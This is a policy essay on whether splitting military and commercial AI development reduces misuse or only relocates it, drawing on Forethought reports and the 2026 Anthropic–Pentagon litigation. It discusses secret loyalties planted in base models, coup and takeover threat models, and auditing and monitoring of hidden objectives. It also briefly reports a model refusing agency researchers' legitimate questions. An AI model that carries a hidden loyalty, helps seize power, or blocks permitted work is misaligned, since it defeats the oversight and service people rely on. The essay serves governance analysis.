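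Suppose, using invented numbers, that one institution builds AI for both soldiers and civilians. It has a 10% chance of misuse that would do 100 units of harm, so *E* = 0.10 × 100 = 10. The state then splits it into a commercial institution with a 4% chance of misuse and a military one with a 6% chance. If misuse of either would still do 100 units of harm, *E* = 4 + 6 = 10. Each institution is safer than the original, but total expected harm hasn't changed, so the split counts as relocation.

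Misuse of military AI could well do more harm, because the military can connect the AI to weapons and intelligence. If misuse did 300 units of harm, the military institution's 6% chance of misuse would add 18 units of expected harm. The total would then be 4 + 18 = 22, more than twice what it was before separation. To bring the total back down to 10, the institution would have to cut its chance of misuse to 2%.

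Equal totals can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If a state replaces some fraud against its citizens with persecution of its critics, the calculated total might stay the same, though most people would want to know about the change.

It would be hard to check these numbers against experience. If incidents at commercial developers fell, some of the misuse might have moved to classified networks, where outsiders can't count it. The worst kinds of misuse are also rare, so even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence about whether separation had halved the risk. The chance of ten such years is about 35% if the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, and about 60% if it is 5% a year. It is more useful to ask what each kind of person would need to do to misuse AI, and whether separation makes that harder.

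### Does misuse need one institution or both?

The sum above treats misuse at each institution as a separate event. But some harms can come from either institution, and some plans for misuse need both to cooperate.

Suppose that each of two institutions has an independent 0.10 chance of failing, meaning that someone gets from it whatever the misuse requires. If one failure is enough for the misuse, both institutions must hold to prevent it. The chance that both hold is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the chance of misuse is 0.19, nearly twice the 0.10 for a single institution. If the misuse requires both to fail, its chance is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, a tenth of the figure for a single institution.

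The two institutions may also share a dependency, such as a base model with a secret loyalty. Suppose this dependency has a 0.05 probability of failing, and its failure alone would make the misuse possible at both institutions. If the misuse requires only one of the two institutions, its probability becomes 1 − (0.95 × 0.81) = 0.2305. If it requires both, the probability becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595. For a single institution with the same dependency, the probability would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145.

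| Arrangement | Chance of misuse without a shared failure | Chance with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Two institutions, either is enough | 0.19 | 0.2305 |
| Two institutions, both are needed | 0.01 | 0.0595 |

When misuse needs both institutions, the shared failure raises the chance of misuse almost sixfold, the largest relative increase. Most of that chance now comes from the shared base model. It is still lower than the chance for a single institution, though the gap would narrow if the shared failure were more likely.

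These figures assume that the institutions fail independently apart from the shared failure, that separation doesn't change either one's own chance of failing, and that the misuse does the same harm in every case. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Specialists in nuclear security have had a similar argument about guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear facility can make it less secure, partly because any new guard might be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can have a two-person rule, so that no insider can do anything catastrophic alone. Whether extra guards add or reduce risk therefore depends on whether any one of them can cause a disaster without help.

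Bunn also showed how much the result depends on the model. In one of Sagan's examples, each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition. The force then became much more effective than Sagan's ever was, and its effectiveness eventually declined but never collapsed. No public data showed which version was closer to the truth. Even less evidence supports the probabilities in the table, so they are useful for comparing structures but not for estimating real risk.

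Independence is especially doubtful when misuse needs both institutions. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, from CISAC, a Stanford University centre for international security, warns organisations not to assume that insider conspiracies are impossible. If a plotter in one institution can recruit a friend in the other, the chance that both fail is higher than the 0.01 that independence implies, and could be as high as 0.10 if a failure in one always came with a failure in the other. Many people in military and commercial AI have worked together, which would make it easier for them to recruit each other.

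Which structure applies depends on the kind of misuse:

- **Theft** needs only one institution if both hold equally dangerous models. A foreign service can attack whichever has the weaker security, and the same goes for an insider who wants to leak a model. Each institution would have to reduce its own chance of failing to about 5% just to bring the combined chance back to 10%.
- **Misuse by ordinary customers** involves only the commercial institution. Separation reduces it only if the company ends up selling less dangerous models or guarding them better.
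- **Repression** may need both institutions before separation and only one afterwards. While a company runs the military's model and is able to refuse, an official needs the company to go along. Once the military has its own model, the official needs only the military. On the figures above, without a shared failure, the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The increase would be smaller if the company was never likely to notice or refuse.
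- **A secret loyalty planted by a company executive** works the other way round. If the military uses the company's model, the executive may need no help from anyone in the military. If the military trains its own model from scratch, the executive needs an accomplice there. Fine-tuning the company's base model might not be enough to protect the military, because the loyalty could survive it.

Coups are harder to classify as reduced or relocated. If commanders control the weapons and a company has the best AI for planning and hacking, a plot might need people in both institutions. But in Forethought's scenarios, an executive whose AI was far enough ahead could hack the military's weapons or secretly build new ones without a commander's help. A commander with a similar lead wouldn't need the company. Separation therefore protects better against a coup if neither institution gets far ahead of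 the other.

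## The case that separation reduces misuse

The case for separating military from commercial AI development has four premises:

1. No single group should control both armed force and the leading AI capability.
2. Two capable institutions can inspect and check each other.
3. Developers can keep capabilities made for war out of products sold to the public.
4. Civilian research stays open to outside scrutiny if it is separate from military work.

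If all four premises are true, separation makes it harder for leaders to seize power, gives criminals less dangerous products to buy and helps outsiders notice problems. But one premise can be false while the others are true, so separation might, for example, make a coup less likely without reducing crime.

### Armed force and the leading AI

An AI-enabled coup requires force and an advantage over everyone who might resist. A chief executive whose company leads in AI and also supplies the armed forces could have both, because the company could supply the military with models secretly trained to obey that executive. If the company did no military work, a disloyal executive would need another way to gain control of weapons.

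Yet separation could put force and the leading AI in the same hands, because a military institution that trained the country's best model would already have weapons. A company also doesn't need a defence contract to acquire force. Forethought points out in its report on coups that a factory for general-purpose drones and robots might switch quickly and discreetly to making weapons. A ban on military contracts wouldn't cover that factory. Forethought wants overseers to look at what a factory could produce, whatever its owner built it for.

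Supporters of separation can reply that the state should divide control inside the military too. In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that the military use several independent suppliers, so that no supplier could take power alone by subverting its own systems. They would also distribute command. In one version, junior officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general can use a large force only by going through them. In another, a large group of weapons acts together, but several people must approve its orders and a court may be able to veto unlawful ones. Both the executive and the legislature would oversee research on powerful weapons, even when the government does the research itself.

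Other proposals are more speculative. Autonomous weapons could be designed never to fire on citizens at home, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. The weapons could also have a remote off switch that doesn't rely on a neural network's judgement. Several people would need to share control of that switch, because a plotter who held it alone could disable the units that might stop him.

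Having several military suppliers is not enough to guard against a coup if they all depend on one AI project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms each build a third of a robot army, and that a coup requires subverting the systems of at least two. If a plotter has an independent 5% chance of subverting each firm's systems, the chance of subverting at least two is about 0.7%. If all three firms use the same project's models to design or pilot their weapons, and the plotter has a 5% chance of subverting those models, the chance of a coup is at least 5%.

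Forethought thinks that if one AI project is far ahead, defence contractors may have little choice but to use its AI, because they couldn't stay competitive without it. That AI could also cause a shared failure by accident. If it designed weapons in a hurry and reused the same software in most of them, a hacker who found a few flaws could take over much of the military's force.

This warning counts against the simplest form of separation, in which the Pentagon would move all the work from its present suppliers to one military laboratory. Every system would then depend on that laboratory's models. Keeping several independent sources would require at least two laboratories that each trained their own base models, which would cost much more. The military's AI would also have to be good enough that the military didn't need the companies' models, but not so advanced that nobody outside the military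 could resist its commanders.

### Inspection by a second institution

Finding a secret loyalty takes expert knowledge. Forethought wants auditors to have access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code with a detailed record of changes. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

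A second institution that trains frontier models would have people who know how to look for signs of misuse at the first. It could also use its own AI to monitor the first institution's models in high-stakes settings, which would limit the damage if those models were disloyal.

But neither institution would be keen to let the other inspect it. Training code is among a commercial developer's most valuable secrets, and a military institution's training data may include classified intelligence. Any inspector with deep access could also copy something. Inspection would probably go only one way, because the state can force a company to accept inspectors but a company can't force the military to.

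Outside auditors could get around some of this secrecy. Forethought suggests they might query an AI system that has access to the sensitive material but can't leak it. A legislature could also send inspectors with security clearances into the military institution, so the institution would not have to open its files to a company.

The inspectors would still need the power to act on what they found. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must let the board in and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. The commission that regulates civilian nuclear power makes binding rules. If military AI had only a body like the safety board, the military could deploy a model even after inspectors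 found a secret loyalty in it.

Mutual inspection needs two institutions of similar ability, because an inspector who is years behind may not understand what a model's builders have done. Each institution also needs access to the other, and someone outside the military must be able to order a halt.

### Keeping military capabilities out of public products

A commercial developer with no military customers has little reason to train a model to select targets or design weapons, and no classified data to train it on. If a capability depends on such training, separation can keep it away from ordinary customers, including criminals.

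GPT-6 Astra became very good at breaking into computers even though it is a general-purpose commercial model. Attackers and defenders need much the same skills, so a company that wanted only to write secure software for banks might still build a model that could be used to rob them.

The defence of the premise has to make a narrower claim, that some capabilities need military training even if others don't. Forethought would treat each kind of capability differently. Few people would have access to AI that is good at military research, and several government bodies would oversee it. People who protect critical systems would get powerful cyber AI before other users, under close monitoring so that they could not secretly exploit the flaws they found. Company staff and auditors would both have access to AI that is good at AI research, because they need it to find secret loyalties. The public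 would get most strategic and analytical AI, so that no leader had a monopoly on good advice.

Developers may not be able to separate dangerous capabilities neatly from useful ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible.

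A military institution would have an advantage in monitoring its users. Misuse may become visible only over many sessions, so Forethought suggests reviewing logs alongside each user's role and official duties. The military knows what an analyst's job is, whereas OpenAI knows little about most of its customers. But reviewing logs afterwards helps much less if a single answer is enough to cause harm, as it might be with a weapon.

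The premise is most plausible for capabilities that depend on classified data or specialised military tasks, and least plausible for cyberattacks, where commercial customers want most of the same skills.

### Outside scrutiny of civilian research

If military work restricts what civilian researchers can publish, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, a commercial developer without classified projects would have one fewer reason for secrecy. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using their AI, for what and with how much computing power. It also wants them to publish the specifications that describe how each model should behave. Where publication would be dangerous, developers would share the information with many of their own employees, independent auditors, officials and legislators from all the major parties.

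Companies would still have commercial reasons to keep much about their AI secret after separation. The state would also have moved the work that most needs scrutiny, such as AI that controls missiles, into an institution that outsiders can't enter, so journalists might learn less about it even as they learn more about public chatbots.

For the argument to hold, legislators would have to require openness from the civilian side and arrange separate oversight for the military side. The United States already has some of the offices needed for that oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the defense secretary must report the findings of the Pentagon's inspector general to Congress twice a year. These reports become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. The Government Accountability Office investigates how agencies spend public money. But she doubts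 that either office has the technical expertise to examine an advanced AI project, and suggests appointing a special inspector general, as the government did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

Employees are another possible source of information. American law protects defence contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely its worst risks are and when they might arrive. Some agencies also have formal channels for staff who disagree with a policy or think a practice is unsafe. The government's Office of Special Counsel says it is still "untested" whether whistleblower law covers people who use these channels.

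Open civilian research reveals little about military AI unless civilian and military developers use similar methods. If they do, a university laboratory that finds a weakness in a public model can warn the military that its own models may share it. The further the military departs from civilian methods, the more it has to rely on its own inspectors.

### The number of frontier projects

People who worry about concentrated power over AI often ask whether there should be one frontier project or several. Whether military and commercial work should be separate is a different question, because several companies can all serve the military, and one company can monopolise commercial AI while a separate laboratory does military work.

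| | Developers serve both markets | Military and commercial developers are separate |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer on the commercial side | One company supplies the public and the armed forces | One company supplies the public; a military laboratory supplies the armed forces |
| Several leading developers on the commercial side | Several companies supply both, as in the United States in 2026 | Several companies supply the public; one or more military laboratories supply the armed forces |

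In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it might spend more time on safety. But teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's models, or when customers want safer products and can recognise them. The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a larger lead and more room to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own chips.

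Hadshar and Davidson are more worried about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would be under less commercial pressure to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have access to weaker systems. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president has more time for one project than for five. Lawmakers could require the project to share its models and limit its lobbying. But a powerful project might get rid of those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

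They conclude, with great uncertainty, that a single project is "probably net bad", and they call their work a rough research note. They would change their minds if, for example, regulators couldn't restrain racing between companies or someone designed robust checks for a single project. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentration in return for less racing. They think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects.

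Little of this argument for several projects supports a military laboratory in particular. A second company would sell AI to the public and could be fairly independent of the government, but a military laboratory would offer neither benefit. It could bring expertise in finding secret loyalties, but it would answer to the same president who already had influence over the first project. It might also start a race if it feared falling behind the companies.

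### Keeping a central project from becoming a military instrument

If a state merged frontier development into one project, rules about who controls it might keep the armed forces from taking it over. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it could not make them alone.

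Armed forces set up their own classified satellite systems, but the Pentagon also wanted to use Intelsat, the civilian network, for all unclassified communication. The Pentagon preferred satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator, because they worked with simple ground stations that soldiers might be able to carry. Intelsat used this type of satellite, and military needs had helped to shape the network.

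Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an AI version of Intelsat. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members would include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies would develop the AI under contract. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five others. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if technically feasible, and all of them could use kill switches in the data centres. Founders could also rule out AI that was loyal to a single country or person.

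These rules would make it hard for the American military to seize the project for itself, but they wouldn't keep the project civilian. The draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries that follow certain rules, but it has no general ban on military use, so the founders could agree to put the AI in their weapons. Members would also need approval to train frontier models elsewhere, which would make it harder for their militaries to have separate AI systems the way they had separate satellites. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought suggests AI might be able to check that nobody uses the base models for military purposes, but calls this "far from certain". The 2026 plan is tentative too, and its author doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

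Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project under the US government alone. A civilian-led board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one internally. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, unlike the advice that four physicists gave the government's Interim Committee on nuclear energy in 1945. Any technical employee could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

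The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but other parts of the government would decide its strategic uses. A model could therefore pass every safety check and then immediately be used in a weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risks of concentrated power are beyond the scope of her report. Forethought's safeguards for a central project address these risks more directly. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and the legislature might have to approve its senior appointments. Several organisations could also have licences to adapt and sell its models.

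Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for a coup attempt by its own staff, and she says stopping one might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. The military could be relied on to intervene only if its own weapons and communications did not run on the project's AI.

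## What is lost when companies no longer set limits on military use

People who think separation only moves misuse argue that it removes checks on military use. A company can write limits into its contract with a military customer and train its model to refuse some requests. Outside researchers test the public version of the model, and employees who dislike a military project can resign or talk to journalists. A military institution that trained its own model would set its own limits, pick its own testers and classify what they found. Fewer people could then stop or expose an official who wanted to use the model to spy on political opponents.

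Any step in that argument could be wrong. A contract doesn't restrain a customer if the company can't see how the model is used, and a military institution might have effective checks of its own. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test because it produced sworn statements, two conflicting judgments and contract documents.

### Anthropic's two limits

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans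 and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon did not object to these two limits at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then gave it a top-secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

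Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic believed AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people. Its analysts would never have time to read them all, but a model could do so and describe each person's habits. Anthropic also said dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

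Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Two days later, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after which Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

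### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a district court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

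| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Section 3252 | Lin temporarily blocked the designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | 2018 Act | The judges refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Section 3252 | Lin struck the designation down |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | 2018 Act | The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one |

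Both spring rulings were provisional. In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets its AI during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. They declined to block the designation while the case continued.

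Lin's final ruling in August depended largely on the government's motive. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence. The morning after it, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive settings. Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, writing that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but couldn't punish a critic. She also held that the government had denied the company a fair hearing before the designation, and that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply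 chain risk.

Michael replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for saying this, because Lin had struck down only one of the two designations.

The appeals court then upheld the other. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded from the same events that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract. He added that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only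 when the talks broke down.

The majority also held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. It reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should carry a meaning similar to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which appear beside it in the law. Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

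On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the judges rehear the case and change the result, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the 2018 Act. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

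### Contract terms and trained refusals

A vendor restriction and a trained refusal are different kinds of check, and the two courts focused on different ones. Lin looked mainly at the restriction, which she found was "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. According to The Intercept, when an interviewer asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

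A company in that position would learn of a violation only if somebody told it. Even a developer that hosts the model may find violations little easier to detect if the contract forbids it to keep the customer's data, because it will have nothing to examine afterwards.

Trained refusals don't depend on the company monitoring how its model is used, and they were central to the appeals court's reasoning. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the Pentagon's fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation.

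The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose case Lin also discusses. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Because the staff had used commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, the incident is poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. But it illustrates that a refusal takes effect immediately, whoever is using the model, while a contract clause has no effect until someone enforces it.

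Refusals are also a crude check, because the request and any documents a model receives usually don't show what the answer is for. An official could divide a surveillance project into tasks that look innocent, such as summarising a spreadsheet of phone calls. If the military has the model's weights, it can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

A separate military institution could train its own models to refuse some orders, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters. But the institution's leaders would decide which refusals to include, and they are among the people the refusals should restrain. The institution would know what data went into its models, but would still struggle to predict everything they might do. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like hardware.

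### OpenAI's limits and the contract records

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but it told The Intercept that the signed agreement also contains the limits it had stated publicly on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

The contract wording that OpenAI published in February is narrower on weapons than Anthropic's limit. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or Pentagon policy require human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this clause would permit more, while Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements that OpenAI and the Pentagon had described "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

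Redactions in the contract records that The Intercept published on 8 September 2026 leave it unclear how much protection OpenAI has. The records show more about what the Pentagon wanted. The request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in version P00003 of the contract, and Biddle found a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicating that the company had agreed to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

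OpenAI maintains that the released text is a draft whose wording it rejected. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told The Intercept there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. Both accounts could be honest if two texts had the same number. Settling the question would take a clean copy of the signed agreement, which the public doesn't have.

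Two researchers interviewed by The Intercept doubted that the companies were much of a check. Sophia Goodfriend of the University of Cambridge noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had proclaimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That phrase may refer only to software agents, so the contracts don't prove that either company broke its word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to a clause in which the companies agree to forecast the risks of their own products. She called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment instead. Her criticism matters for the relocation argument because a supplier's reports on its own products aren't independent testing, so the military wouldn't lose independent testing through separation.

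Lin similarly found that cloud companies and the Pentagon test a new Claude model before the military uses it, and that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. A separate military model would remove the cloud companies from the process, but the Pentagon already does some of the testing. If that model had no public counterpart, the bigger loss would be the research that academics and other outsiders do on the public model.

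### Were vendor restrictions an effective check?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, and by May eight companies had agreed to lawful operational use on classified networks. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's limits stopped any particular act of surveillance or weapon. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, the military kept using Claude in its bombardment of Iran after Hegseth announced the ban, including for "target identification". This may not have violated Anthropic's terms, which did not rule out targeting with people in charge, but it suggests how much the military could do without crossing either limit.

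Having several suppliers protects the military from depending on one company, but it also makes it much less likely that a refusal will prevent misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official makes an illegitimate request and each company has a 50% chance of noticing and refusing it. With one supplier, the official fails half the time. With four that decide independently, the official fails only if all four refuse, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

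Companies can also abandon their own limits. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on using AI for surveillance and weapons in 2025. The appeals court's decision gives companies another reason to do so. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, called the designation politically motivated. Anthropic withstood the exclusion, and the appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. A smaller company might not be able to take the same risk.

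The restrictions did far more to make the dispute public. If the Pentagon had trained its own model, "all lawful uses" could have been a line in an internal instruction. Because a company had to agree to it, the emails became evidence in court, Hegseth had to send letters to congressional committees, and Congress was briefed on the dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same military work. Engineers in a military laboratory would find it harder to do this because they could be prosecuted for revealing classified information. Company engineers with security clearances face the same risk, at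 least for what they see on classified networks.

Even the contract records exist because the Pentagon was dealing with an outside company. A military institution building its own AI would also have to answer freedom-of-information requests, but it could classify its internal instructions, and courts rarely overrule such decisions. The government did redact some of the contract records to protect corporate secrets, though, and it couldn't use that justification if it built the AI itself.

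A company that rarely notices or refuses misuse adds little protection against repression, so removing it would not raise the chance from 0.01 to 0.10, the probabilities used earlier, and the rise might be quite small. Separation would remove more protection when the state openly asks for a power that the law doesn't clearly forbid, because the company could have refused the request and the public could have heard about it.

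### The democratic objection

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the commander-in-chief and the American people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives". His language was extravagant, but the argument behind it is serious.

Voters can remove a president and legislators can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can remove Amodei. If his company can stop a form of surveillance that most people would hate, it can also stop something most people support, such as the defence of an ally whose government its executives dislike. People who are glad that Anthropic refused might feel differently if a chief executive with the opposite politics had the same power. Executives don't usually see the intelligence a commander acts on, and they don't have to answer to the families if soldiers die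 because a tool failed.

Company limits also raise practical worries. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but a commander under missile attack would not want to have to make even that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses", though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

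Anthropic offered to decline the business, and Amodei told the Pentagon several times that he would help it move to another supplier. A company that steps aside has no veto as long as others can do the work. This argument is weaker if one company is far ahead, because the Pentagon would then have to accept its terms or use a worse model, and the company's usage policy would become national policy in practice.

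Elected institutions should have the last word, as the objection says, but the executive branch is only one of them. "All lawful uses" includes whatever Congress has not yet prohibited, and the executive branch's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, in opinions the public can't read. Anyone who objects to unelected company executives setting the limits should want legislators to set them openly, and should be nearly as uncomfortable with a military laboratory whose rules most legislators never see.

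The objection also partly supports separation. A state with its own capable institution would not need to threaten a company that refused to help. It could let Anthropic keep its limits and, if the law allowed, build what it wanted itself.

### Which public rules would still apply

Much AI law already exempts military uses. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a company or a ministry makes it. A dedicated military version of a commercial model is therefore already outside the Act.

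The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, but it still covers the public model from which a military version is made. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, and for the most capable models it must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A military that adapts such a model gets some benefit from this work. An institution that trained a purely military model from scratch would have none of these duties under the Act, though the exemption would end if, for example, a police force borrowed the model for ordinary law enforcement.

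American rules have a similar gap. The White House budget office's 2025 rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and ensure that people can oversee it, but they exclude national security systems. Under the legal definition that Lin cites, these include systems for intelligence work, for commanding military forces and for equipment integral to a weapon. Separation would therefore change nothing under these rules. It would matter more under California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. A federal military laboratory would almost certainly fall outside that law, because states generally can't regulate the federal government's operations.

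The laws of war would still apply, no matter who trained the model used to suggest targets. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians, and they may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, would also still apply. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit went further. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it, though it must notify congressional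 committees if it does.

On surveillance, a military laboratory would have to obey the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and the statutes on intelligence collection, like the rest of the government. These laws offer less protection against the analysis of data that an agency has bought lawfully, a gap that worried Anthropic. If that analysis counts as misuse, separation could remove the only rule against it, the company's own, until Congress wrote another.

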